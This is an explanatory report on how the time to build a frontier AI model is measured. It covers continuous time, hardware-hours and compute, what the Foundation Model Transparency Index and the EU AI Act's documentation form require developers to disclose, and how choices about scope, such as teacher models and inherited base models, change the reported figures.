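# How long a frontier AI model takes to build: continuous time, hardware-hours and what the figure should cover

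## Two measures of how long a model took to build

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, as GPT-4 was in 2023. Building one takes months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers, regulators and researchers measure how long this takes in two ways. One is calendar time, the days or months between a start date and an end date. The other is chip hours, the hours that the computer chips ran, added up over all the chips. People call both "training time", and both can be given in hours, so they are easy to confuse. Doubling the number of chips can roughly halve the calendar time while total chip hours stay about the same.

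### From data to release

Developers and their contractors first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They filter out duplicates and harmful content and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Researchers also run experiments, usually on smaller models, to decide how large the final model should be, what mix of data to train it on and which training settings work.

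The next step is pre-training, the first and usually longest training stage, which takes weeks or months. The model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch the training software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that store what it has learned. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The final training run is the training that produced the released model's weights, excluding experiments and abandoned attempts.

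Developers also test the model through evaluations, which measure its capabilities or risks, and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make it fail or cause harm. They release the model last, often as part of a product such as a chatbot, with content filters and other software around it. These stages overlap. Teams alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and many keep updating a model after release, so outsiders can't easily tell when the work began or ended.

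The computing runs on AI chips, processors designed to do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google has its own, the TPU. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives a price of $34,000 for Nvidia's H100 in 2022 and a power draw of around 1,000 watts for a single AI chip at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model, so developers connect thousands of them in a data centre and run them as one machine, called a cluster.

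A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, like a person-hour of labor. Ten GPUs running for six hours use 60 GPU-hours, and so do 60 GPUs running for one hour.

### The identity that connects them

Continuous time, T, is the calendar time from a stated start to a stated end, pauses included. Engineers also call it wall-clock time. Hardware-hours, H, are the sum, over all chips, of the hours for which the developer used or reserved each one. A figure in hardware-hours should name the chip, as in "H100 GPU-hours". With T in hours, one line of arithmetic links the two:

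**H = average chip count × T**

A run of 2.16 million GPU-hours lasts 90 days on 1,000 chips (1,000 × 24 × 90 = 2,160,000) but only 9 days on 10,000 chips. Readers therefore can't tell how long a run took from its GPU-hours alone.

The chip count in the identity is an average because the number of chips in use varies during a real run. Suppose the developer had 1,200 chips and released them to other work for 15 of the 90 days. The total is still 2.16 million GPU-hours (1,200 × 24 × 75), and the average over the 90 days is still 1,000 chips, although the run was always using either 1,200 chips or none.

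The identity is true by definition, but it doesn't imply that ten times the chips will finish the same job in a tenth of the time. Some calculations have to happen in a fixed order, and chips wait while data moves. A bigger cluster may spend a larger share of its hours waiting, in which case the job needs more hardware-hours in total.

Compute is a third quantity, and people often mix it up with the other two. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the duration of training and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the training actually achieves. Chip count times duration is just hardware-hours,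 so the formula shortens to:

**Training compute = H × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilisation**

An H100 has a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers commonly use for training, and Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. Readers can therefore estimate compute fairly directly from hardware-hours, but to estimate it from continuous time they also need the number of chips.

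Real training runs differ from one another as much as the invented ones do. These four come from Epoch AI's table of training durations and compute for well-known models since 2010. The last column is calculated by division.

| Model | Developer | Training time (days) | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | LG AI Research | 133 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²² |
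| Grok 3 | xAI | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | 180 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²² |
| MegaScale (production) | ByteDance, Peking University | 21 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²³ |

EXAONE 4.0, from the South Korean group LG, trained for about six weeks longer than Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but Grok 3 used about 130 times the compute. Ranking the two models by days would make EXAONE 4.0 look like the larger effort. Falcon-180B and ByteDance's run used almost equal compute, yet one took more than eight times as long as the other.

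Most of the gap between EXAONE 4.0 and Grok 3 must come from the number of chips. The table has no column for hardware-hours, but they can be estimated roughly. Tom's Hardware reported that xAI pre-trained Grok 3 on 100,000 H100s. If all of them ran for the full 90 days, they supplied 216 million H100-hours, and reaching 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 45% utilisation, which is within the usual range. If EXAONE 4.0 had also been trained on H100s, at 20% to 60% utilisation, it would have needed between 1.3 and 3.8 million H100-hours, or roughly 400 to 1,200 chips running for 133 days. These estimates have a wide margin of error, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

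### Which figure for which question

Continuous time is the measure to use for questions about pace and scheduling. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a developer still in the middle of a very long run. The estimate is loose, with a 90% interval of about 6 to 14 months, and on the trend Epoch AI measured, frontier developers would reach the limit around 2027. T would then stop growing. By the identity above, hardware-hours could still rise if clusters grew, so a series of GPU-hour totals would not reveal the limit.

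Calendar time also determines how long outsiders have to react. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is treated as potentially posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass that threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend treating the developer as knowing this once it has committed its chips to the run, which happens a few days to two weeks before training begins.

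At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which is about 290 days on a cluster of 1,000 H100s and three days on a cluster of 100,000. If the developer commits its chips a week before training starts and then takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice arrives on the seventh day of training. The Commission then has about nine months before a model on the small cluster crosses the threshold, whereas a model on the large cluster crossed it four days earlier. Hardware-hours don't show this difference because they are the same in both cases.

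For cost, energy and compute the better starting point is hardware-hours. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent 246 million H100-hours on training Grok 4, Grok 3's successor. Renting an H100 cost around $2 an hour, which makes about $490 million. The energy estimate takes a few more steps:

- An H100 of the type in xAI's data centre draws at most 700 watts.
- Other computing equipment, such as network switches, multiplies that by 2.03.
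- Cooling and power conversion multiply it by a further 1.2.
- Average draw during training is about three quarters of the peak.

Multiplying this by 246 million H100-hours gives roughly 310 gigawatt-hours. Neither that figure nor the rental estimate includes a start or end date. On these assumptions, half the chips running for twice as long would use the same energy and cost the same to rent. The weak point is the number of H100-hours, which Epoch AI warns is based largely on xAI's often vague public statements. Any error in that number carries through to both estimates.

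Hardware-hours don't account for the speed of the chip. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 cost six times as much as the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, and does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. An hour on an H100 therefore provides roughly as much computation as a hundred hours on a P100. "One million GPU-hours" with no chip named could describe jobs that differ a hundredfold in compute, so comparisons between developers with different hardware need a conversion first.

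### The work behind the number

So far, "the run" has meant a piece of work with a clear beginning and end, but somebody has to choose those limits. The choice determines the scope of a reported duration, which is the stages of work it covers, and can change the reported duration more than any measurement error.

Erben and colleagues give typical timings for a frontier project. Infrastructure planning begins 3 to 12 months before training, architectural design 1 to 3 months before, and scaling experiments 2 to 6 weeks before. The full training run then lasts 2 to 6 months. For the same model, a developer could truthfully report 2 to 6 months by counting only the training run, or 5 to 18 months by counting from the start of infrastructure planning.

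Scope matters at least as much for hardware-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with what the final training runs of their released models cost. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The percentages have wide error bars and cover all of a company's models over about a year, so they don't apply directly to a single model. Still, where companies rent chips by the hour, spending tracks hardware-hours fairly closely, so a company in OpenAI's position that counted all its research computing would report around ten times the total for final runs alone.

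The compute and training-time figures for EXAONE 4.0 may not cover the same work. LG AI Research's *EXAONE 4.0* (2025) gives 2.69 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the compute for pre-training on 14 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. This matches a standard approximation for pre-training compute, six operations per parameter per token, for a model with 32 billion parameters: 6 × 32 billion × 14 trillion ≈ 2.69 × 10²⁴. The compute figure therefore leaves out post-training, which LG carried out in five stages, including reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's table lists 133 days of "training time" beside that figure, with no breakdown by stage. If the 133 days include post-training, the chip count calculated from them above is a little too low.

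People who ask for the figure don't always specify what it should cover, either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, names its indicator after the "final training run", but its question is about the time "required to build the model". The second phrase also covers planning, data work, experiments and, on some readings, the weeks of evaluation and red-teaming before release. A developer that answers "90 days" may mean pre-training alone or everything from the first experiment to the last safety test, so the number has no definite meaning as a time to build unless the developer says which.

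## What disclosure standards ask developers to report

Developers can follow two standards when reporting how long a model took to build. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a public scorecard run by academics, and companies don't have to follow it. The European Union's Model Documentation Form helps developers meet a legal duty, and only regulators see the training time reported in it. Under both, developers now report continuous time and hardware time, and they choose which stages of work to count.

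### The transparency index, 2023 to 2025

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on what they had published about their main foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. It used 100 indicators, each worth one point. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched the index in October 2023 with colleagues at MIT and Princeton. Some developers disclosed very little at the time. OpenAI, for example, openly left the hardware and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4.

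One of the 100 indicators, "Development duration", was about the time required to build the model. A developer earned the point by stating the continuous time in weeks, days or hours, to one significant figure, so "3 weeks" was enough. The indicator did not cover hardware-hours. The index grouped duration with hardware, compute and energy, and developers averaged 17% on that group. Anthropic, Amazon, AI21 Labs and Inflection scored zero on the whole group, including duration.

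The second edition, in May 2024, kept the same indicators but asked companies to write their own reports. Companies could include information they had never published, and several disclosed their training compute and hardware for the first time.

For the third edition, in December 2025, the index team rewrote the indicators. The new rule for duration appears in every company's report, including Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. A developer now has to give:

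- the continuous time, in weeks, days or hours, to one significant figure;
- the hardware-hours, also to one significant figure;
- the type of chip.

The index team's sample answer is 90 days and 40,000 H100 GPU-days, which works out to an average of about 440 chips. The sample uses GPU-days, although the rule is about hours. The same amount in GPU-hours is 960,000, so a reader who missed the change of unit would be wrong by a factor of 24.

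A developer that published only "3 weeks" would have earned the point in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025, so a company that lost the point in 2025 may have disclosed as much as before. The December 2025 edition is the current one, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Rounding to one significant figure can introduce large errors. A run of 149 days becomes 100 days, a third too low, and 1.5 million GPU-hours become 2 million, a third too high. If a developer reported both rounded numbers for the same run, readers would calculate an average of 833 chips when the true average was about 420. The rule only sets a minimum, so developers can report more digits.

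### What the duration has to cover

In 2025 the index team added "final training run" to the indicator's name but kept the broader question about the time needed to build the model.

Compute has two indicators, one for the final training run across all its stages and one that adds experiments. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, answered both for its model Palmyra X5. Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report* lists 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the final run and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with experiments included, which is 25 times as much. Duration has only one indicator, which Writer answered with 340,000 GPU-hours. If its chips worked at the same rate during experiments, a broad reading of the duration question that includes them would give about 8.5 million GPU-hours.

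The index team doesn't settle which reading is right. In the notes to the indicator, it doesn't require developers to break the duration into phases, but it asks them to make clear what the duration covers, such as training alone or training followed by evaluation and red-teaming. The 2023 edition also required no breakdown and asked for the same clarification.

Suppose two developers each train a model for 90 days and then test it for 45. One reports "90 days of training" and the other "135 days of training, evaluation and red-teaming". Both earn the point if they also report hardware-hours and a chip type, even though the second figure is 50% higher for the same work.

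That rule is reasonable for an index that measures openness, because developers divide their work into stages differently and a fixed scope might require some to report a period they never tracked. But it means readers can't rank companies by the durations they report, even when every company has earned the point.

The condition that the scope be clear is also less strict than it seems, because the sample answer states only that the model "was trained" over 90 days, and a reader can't tell whether that includes post-training. The notes on energy use require the developer to make clear whether the figure covers a single run or also additional runs, the search for good training settings, or the training of helper models such as reward models, which score another model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A developer could answer the same questions about training time in a sentence.

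### Which companies earned the point

At least three of the 13 companies in the 2025 index earned the duration point, and at least four did not.

| Company | Model | Point | Continuous time | Hardware-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.0 8B | Yes | 120 days | 832,102 (H100) |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Yes | About 4 weeks | 340,000 (A100 and H100 together) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 67 days | 2.8 million (H800) |
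| Meta | Llama 4 | No | Not given | 7.38 million (H100), pre-training only |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | No | Not given | No total |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | No | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | Not given | Not given |

The three successful answers don't cover the same work. IBM says only that the model "was trained" over the period. Writer is no more specific in its answer on duration, but in its answer on energy, which starts from the same 340,000 GPU-hours, it explains that they include pre-training and fine-tuning but exclude research and the search for training settings. The index team calculated DeepSeek's 67 days itself.

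Stanford CRFM (2025) prepared the report for six companies, including DeepSeek. DeepSeek built R1, a model trained to reason step by step, on an earlier model called V3. It had published that V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* explains that the index team used these figures to calculate 55 days of pre-training (2,664 ÷ 180 × 3.7). The team then added 12 days and 147,000 GPU-hours for the later work on R1.

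Someone else could have added up the same published numbers differently:

- The 67 days are the lengths of separate stages added together. Continuous time would run from the start of the first stage to the end of the last, including any weeks in between when nothing was training.
- The sum leaves out 119,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on teaching V3 to handle longer texts. On its 2,048 chips, that is about two and a half days.
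- The sum includes 198 hours of training for R1-Zero, a separate model whose outputs DeepSeek used as training material for R1. Under a strict definition of the final training run, those eight days come out and the total falls to just under 60 days.

Rounded to one significant figure, the total is 70 days and 3 million GPU-hours with or without the longer-text stage. Removing R1-Zero lowers the 70 days to 60. These differences don't make the index team's answer wrong, because nobody has specified which stages count. But the "67 days" in the report is an outsider's reconstruction, and quoting it as DeepSeek's own figure for how long R1 took is a mistake.

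Writer's answer raises a different problem, which is that its hardware figures are hard to reconcile with its reported compute. The time and the hours agree, since 512 chips running for 28 days make about 344,000 GPU-hours. But Writer describes the chips as a mixture of A100s and H100s without giving the split, and elsewhere in the same report it lists 512 H100s. An A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so the split greatly affects any estimate of compute. Even if every chip was an H100, 340,000 hours at full 16-bit speed would supply only about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Writer reported for the final run. That would mean 100% utilisation, where 20% to 60% is typical. Perhaps Writer trained in a faster 8-bit format, or perhaps one of the numbers is wrong. Writer earned the point either way, because the scoring rule only requires a company to disclose the figures and doesn't test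 whether they are consistent.

Of the companies that did not earn the point, Meta came closest. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* records 5 million H100-hours for Llama 4 Scout and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick, a total of 7.38 million. Meta gave neither a continuous time nor a number of chips, so readers can't calculate either from the H100-hours.

In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, AI21 Labs states that it used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, but it doesn't give the training time or hardware-hours. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the company disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both in 2025.

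Alibaba wrote in its Qwen 3 technical report that one way of training smaller models took a tenth of the GPU-hours of another. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, the index team gave no point for this because a ratio doesn't show how long either method took.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists duration, hardware, energy and cost as "Not disclosed". This is usual for the most capable models, so outsiders have to estimate how long such a model took to build or how many chip hours it used, as Epoch AI did for Grok 4.

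The index gives companies little reason to change this. Duration is worth one point out of 100, and the companies scored in 2025 averaged 41. Taking part is voluntary, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The companies that earned the point aren't the ones whose training times matter most for policy. IBM's 832,102 H100-hours are less than 0.5% of the 246 million that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4.

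### The EU's Model Documentation Form

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to provide it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Annex XI lists "training time" among the minimum contents but doesn't define the term or name a unit.

The Model Documentation Form was published in July 2025 as part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The form has two entries for training time. In the full entry, for the AI Office, developers describe the period measured and report the wall-clock days and the hardware days for each type of chip. In the short entry, for national authorities, they give only one of four ranges: less than one month, one to three months,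 three to six months, or more than six months.

| Standard | Continuous time | Hardware time | Scope | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index, 2023 and 2024 | To one significant figure | Not required | Must be clear | Everyone |
| Index, 2025 | To one significant figure | Hours, with chip type | Must be clear | Everyone |
| EU form, full entry | Days | Days, by chip type | Developer describes the period | AI Office |
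| EU form, short entry | One of four ranges | Not included | Not included | National authorities |

The full entry is the better of the two EU entries and, on scope, improves on the index. The developer has to describe the period, so "trained for 90 days" would not be a complete answer. The entry doesn't specify which period to choose, so one company could describe pre-training alone and another everything up to the last safety test, but an official at the AI Office would know which period each had used.

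National authorities see only the ranges, so they learn much less. A 35-day run and an 85-day run fall in the same range, and Grok 3's 90 days fall almost exactly on the boundary between two. A model's range can also depend on which work the developer counts. Suppose two developers each train for 80 days and then spend three weeks on safety testing. One counts only the training and ticks "one to three months", while the other counts all 101 days and ticks "three to six months". An official would conclude that the second model took longer to build.

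Companies that build products on a model don't receive either entry, because the Act has a separate list for them, Annex XII, that doesn't include training time. The public has no right to see the form. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical details public, don't have to draw up the Annex XI documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

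The duty in Annex XI applies whether or not a developer signs the code. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which doesn't contain the form. Both must still document training time for any model the duty covers, but they can choose their own format. Because the Annex doesn't define training time, a company outside the code could record a single number of days and argue that it had complied.

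The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement by the Commission, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models. All seven models in the table of scores were on the market before August 2025, so in late 2026 a regulator may still be unable to make developers report a training time for any of them.

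Enforcement might not make any durations public. A developer can be listed as "Not disclosed" in the index and still have a complete form in its files. A missing public figure therefore doesn't mean that the developer never measured the duration or that it broke the law.

### One answer for both standards

A developer that keeps proper records can satisfy the 2025 index and the full EU entry with the same few lines. For a run on 1,000 H100s, they might read:

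> Training took 80 days of continuous time, including pauses, from the first step of pre-training to the last step of post-training, and used 1.92 million H100 GPU-hours (80,000 GPU-days). These figures exclude data preparation, experiments, abandoned runs, evaluation and red-teaming.

The 80 days determine the range reported to national authorities. The developer can also report the three weeks of testing after training on a separate line, with their own hardware-hours. Readers can then compare the 80 days with another company's training time, or the 101-day total with a figure that includes testing.

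## Choosing when development starts and which work belongs to it

Both standards let developers choose the period they report. A developer has to pick a start date to give a continuous time, and decide which jobs to add up to give hardware-hours. The jobs considered here all come before the last training step, after which the weights are final.

### Four possible start dates

Suppose a developer finishes a model's weights on 30 June. It could count from any of these dates earlier in the year:

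| Starting point | Date | Days until the weights are final | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiments | 6 January | 175 | Project plan, log of the first experiment |
| Data preparation | 3 February | 147 | Job logs, dated versions of the data set |
| First step of pre-training | 17 March | 105 | Training log, first saved copy of the weights, chip reservation |
| Start of post-training | 2 June | 28 | Log of the first post-training job, name and version of the base model |

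All four durations are true, and the longest is more than six times the shortest.

Counting from the first experiments best fits the transparency index's question about the time needed to build the model, because those experiments shape its design. But large developers run experiments all year, and one that wants to report a short duration can describe the early ones as general research. A log shows when an experiment ran but doesn't establish its purpose. A dated project plan or request for chips is better evidence of purpose, because someone wrote it before there was any duration to report.

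Data preparation is a sensible starting point when a developer creates much of the data for one model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out that human-written data is expensive but takes no compute. Months of writing and labelling would lengthen the continuous time but barely change the hardware-hours. However, web pages that a developer collected years ago may go into five different models, so the date of the oldest file is a poor start date for any of them. The first job that prepared the model's own mix of data is a better choice.

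The first step of pre-training is the easiest start date to prove, because the training software records it automatically. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also place the start of a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run, even if smaller experimental runs came earlier. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that cloud companies already log the hardware and duration of each job, but this outside record exists only for developers that rent their chips. For the largest models there should also be a dated compute estimate, since the Commission expects developers to make one before the run begins. The estimate shows when the developer planned the run, which may be some days before the first step.

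Restarts complicate this date. If the run that began on 17 March goes wrong and the developer starts again from scratch on 14 April, counting from the second attempt gives 77 days instead of 105. The guidelines don't cover this case. A workable rule is to count from the first training step whose changes survive in the released weights, here 14 April. If the developer had instead restarted from weights saved on 30 March, the earlier steps would survive and the start would still be 17 March.

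Counting development time from the start of post-training suits a developer that already has a pre-trained base model. The 28 days measure how quickly it can turn that base into a new release, which is useful to anyone trying to predict the next one. But if the base model isn't named, readers could mistake 28 days for the time needed to build the whole model.

### Three sets of counting rules

Three documents give detailed rules about which work to count. *Measuring Training Compute* is a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies. A paper by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, who are academic and non-profit researchers, proposes principles for regulators. The European Commission's guidelines interpret the EU's AI Act. These guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and that enforcement has begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI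 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

| Work | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned runs and branches | Leave out | Count | Leave out if people only learned lessons from them |
| Hyperparameter searches | Not named; leave out as discarded versions | Count | Not named; probably leave out |
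| Synthetic data generation | Not mentioned | Count | Count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Count, unless the teacher is open | Leave out |
| Training a reward model | Not mentioned | Count | Leave out |
| Inherited base model | Not mentioned, except for merged models | Count, unless the base is open | Count |
| Recalculated intermediate results | Leave out | Count | Leave out |

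The Commission's column applies to models that may pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. For smaller models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the weights, so it also excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

Sources disagree over abandoned runs because they have different ideas of what goes into a model. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches because the final model doesn't explicitly contain any information from them. Casper and colleagues count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, even if it wasn't strictly necessary, except work done only to reduce risks to society. The European Commission takes a position in between, counting compute that contributed to the model's capabilities but excluding work that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans".

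That test is hard to apply to hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many small models to find good settings, such as how strongly each batch should change the weights. If engineers read the results and choose the settings, they have learned something and the search does not count. If software passes the settings it picks straight to the final run, nobody has learned anything, and it is unclear whether the search counts. The EU AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was clearer, as it excluded everything before the large pre-training run and named hyperparameter tuning as an example. The final text dropped that cut-off.

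In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, and trains on the best 10. It has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. But the compute for a synthetic data experiment that fails completely doesn't count. A developer could therefore leave out a batch by discarding all of it and calling it a failed experiment, but would have to count the whole batch if it kept a tenth.

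Microsoft wanted the requirement removed, arguing in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that developers rarely use an entire synthetic data set and can't isolate the compute behind the parts they do use. It sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry in June 2025, according to the parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). The final rule avoids much of the problem Microsoft described, because a developer that counts rejected samples needs to know only how long the generating job ran, not which samples ended up in training. The rule also allows an error margin of 30%. Microsoft's objection is stronger when one synthetic data set goes into several models, because the guidelines don't explain how to divide the compute among them.

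### Teacher models and the distillation loophole

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". The student is often much smaller and needs far less training than a model of similar ability built from scratch. If the developer doesn't count the teacher's training, the figures can leave out most of the effort behind the student. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole.

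Training a teacher model can take much more compute than training its student. Suppose a teacher with 300 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Generating 1 trillion tokens for the student adds 6 × 10²³ FLOP, at about two operations per parameter per token. If the student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens in total, its training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

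Under the Commission's rules, the student's total covers generating the teacher's outputs and training the student, which comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total about 12-fold to 2.94 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. On H100s at 40% utilisation, the developer could report 1.7 million GPU-hours without the teacher's training or 20 million with it.

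*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a company could exploit this deliberately by training a teacher model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student model below the threshold. When the paper was written, the Commission hadn't published its final guidelines and the AI Act didn't address the question. Casper and colleagues compared their own principles with the Commission's earlier draft and credited the draft with counting the compute used to train teachers. The final guidelines instead let developers leave that compute out.

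*GPAI Consultation*, comments on the draft by the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe, cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as a large teacher, a model made specifically to train smaller ones. The 7.38 million H100-hours in Meta's transparency report cover the pre-training of two other Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but no work on Behemoth.

Leaving R1's training out of the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 probably mattered less than Casper and colleagues suggest. They argue that the omission made the project appear far cheaper than it was, because DeepSeek had distilled V3 partly from R1. The released version of R1 was built on V3's pre-trained base, so adding R1's full total to V3's would count the same pre-training twice. The work specific to R1 took 147,000 H800-hours, about 5% of the 2.78 million that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 and train it to handle longer texts.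 If the version of R1 used to distill V3 took a similar amount of work, leaving it out made little difference. Experiments and other research were probably a much larger omission.

Counting a teacher's hours in full for each student can count the same hours several times. If one teacher trains five students and the developer adds the teacher's 19 million chip-hours to each student's total, the five totals include 95 million teacher hours, though the chips ran for only 19 million. Each total is acceptable as a measure of what one student depended on, but their sum would greatly overstate the company's chip use.

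Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators could either apply their rules to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or assume that distillation reduces compute by a factor of up to about ten and adjust for it. That factor is a rough guess, and the reductions in the cases they cite range from 2.5 times (60%) to 50 times. It would be simpler for someone reporting hardware-hours to name the teacher, give its hours on a separate line and list the other models distilled from it.

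### When the base model already exists

An inherited base can matter even more than a teacher. DeepSeek published most of the numbers needed to test this for R1. R1's 147,000 GPU-hours, spread over about 12 days, work out to around 510 chips. On that many chips, the 198 hours spent on R1-Zero, in effect a teacher for R1, come to roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, leaving about 46,000 for everything else.

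| What DeepSeek could count for R1 | H800-hours |
|---|---|
| R1's own post-training and data | 46,000 |
| The same, plus R1-Zero | 147,000 |
| R1's own work, plus the V3 base | 2.83 million |
| All of it | 2.93 million |

The largest total is 64 times the smallest. The third row is closest to the Commission's rules, which count the training that produced inherited weights but leave out the training of a teacher model.

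The principles of Casper and colleagues lead to the figure in the last row only through a special exception. They exempt open resources that a developer gets for free, because anyone can use them and records of how they were made are often poor. DeepSeek released V3's weights openly in December 2024, about a month before it released R1. If all open models were exempt, DeepSeek could have left out 95% of R1's hours by publishing V3, its own base model, first. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in, for example, the six months before work on the new model began. A developer could get around this by waiting seven months to start the new model, but a delay that long is a serious disadvantage in this industry.

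The Commission also had to decide whether a model like R1 is a new model. Under the April 2025 draft, a developer's modification of its own model created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the compute that then defined a general-purpose model. R1 would have qualified, because its 147,000 hours, even at 20% utilisation, amount to over 30 times that threshold. The final guidelines reversed this, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. Anything the original developer does after the large pre-training run now belongs to the same model, so R1 would be a further stage of V3.

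A different rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and even then they have to document only the modification. So if DeepSeek and an outside company each spent two weeks fine-tuning V3, DeepSeek's work would extend a lifecycle that began with V3's pre-training, while the outside company's would be a two-week project, probably too small to need documenting.

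Using a minimum amount of compute to decide whether a model is "new" doesn't work very well. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They base this on a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its training compute. By their calculation, the smallest reliably detectable improvement is a 2% fall in error, which takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144). But the formula describes more of the same kind of training, and post-training can change a model's skills with much less compute. R1's post-training took about 5% of the hardware-hours used to train its base model, below both the 15% and the one-third limit, yet it produced a model that reasons step by step. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's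 Legal Edge, reports similar cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed what open models can do with far less than a third of the original compute.

For hardware-hours, the safest practice is to report the new work and the inherited base separately. For continuous time, including the base can produce a meaningless figure. Suppose a developer pre-trained a base from January to March 2025 and post-trained a new version of it in September and October 2026. Counting from the start of pre-training gives 22 months, but the developer worked on this version for only five of them. The developer should report the two months of post-training and give the dates of the earlier pre-training next to them.

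### Which rules carry over to hours and days

The rules about whole jobs apply to hardware-hours as well as compute. Abandoned runs, hyperparameter searches and the training of a teacher model each have their own chip hours, which a developer can include in the total or leave out.

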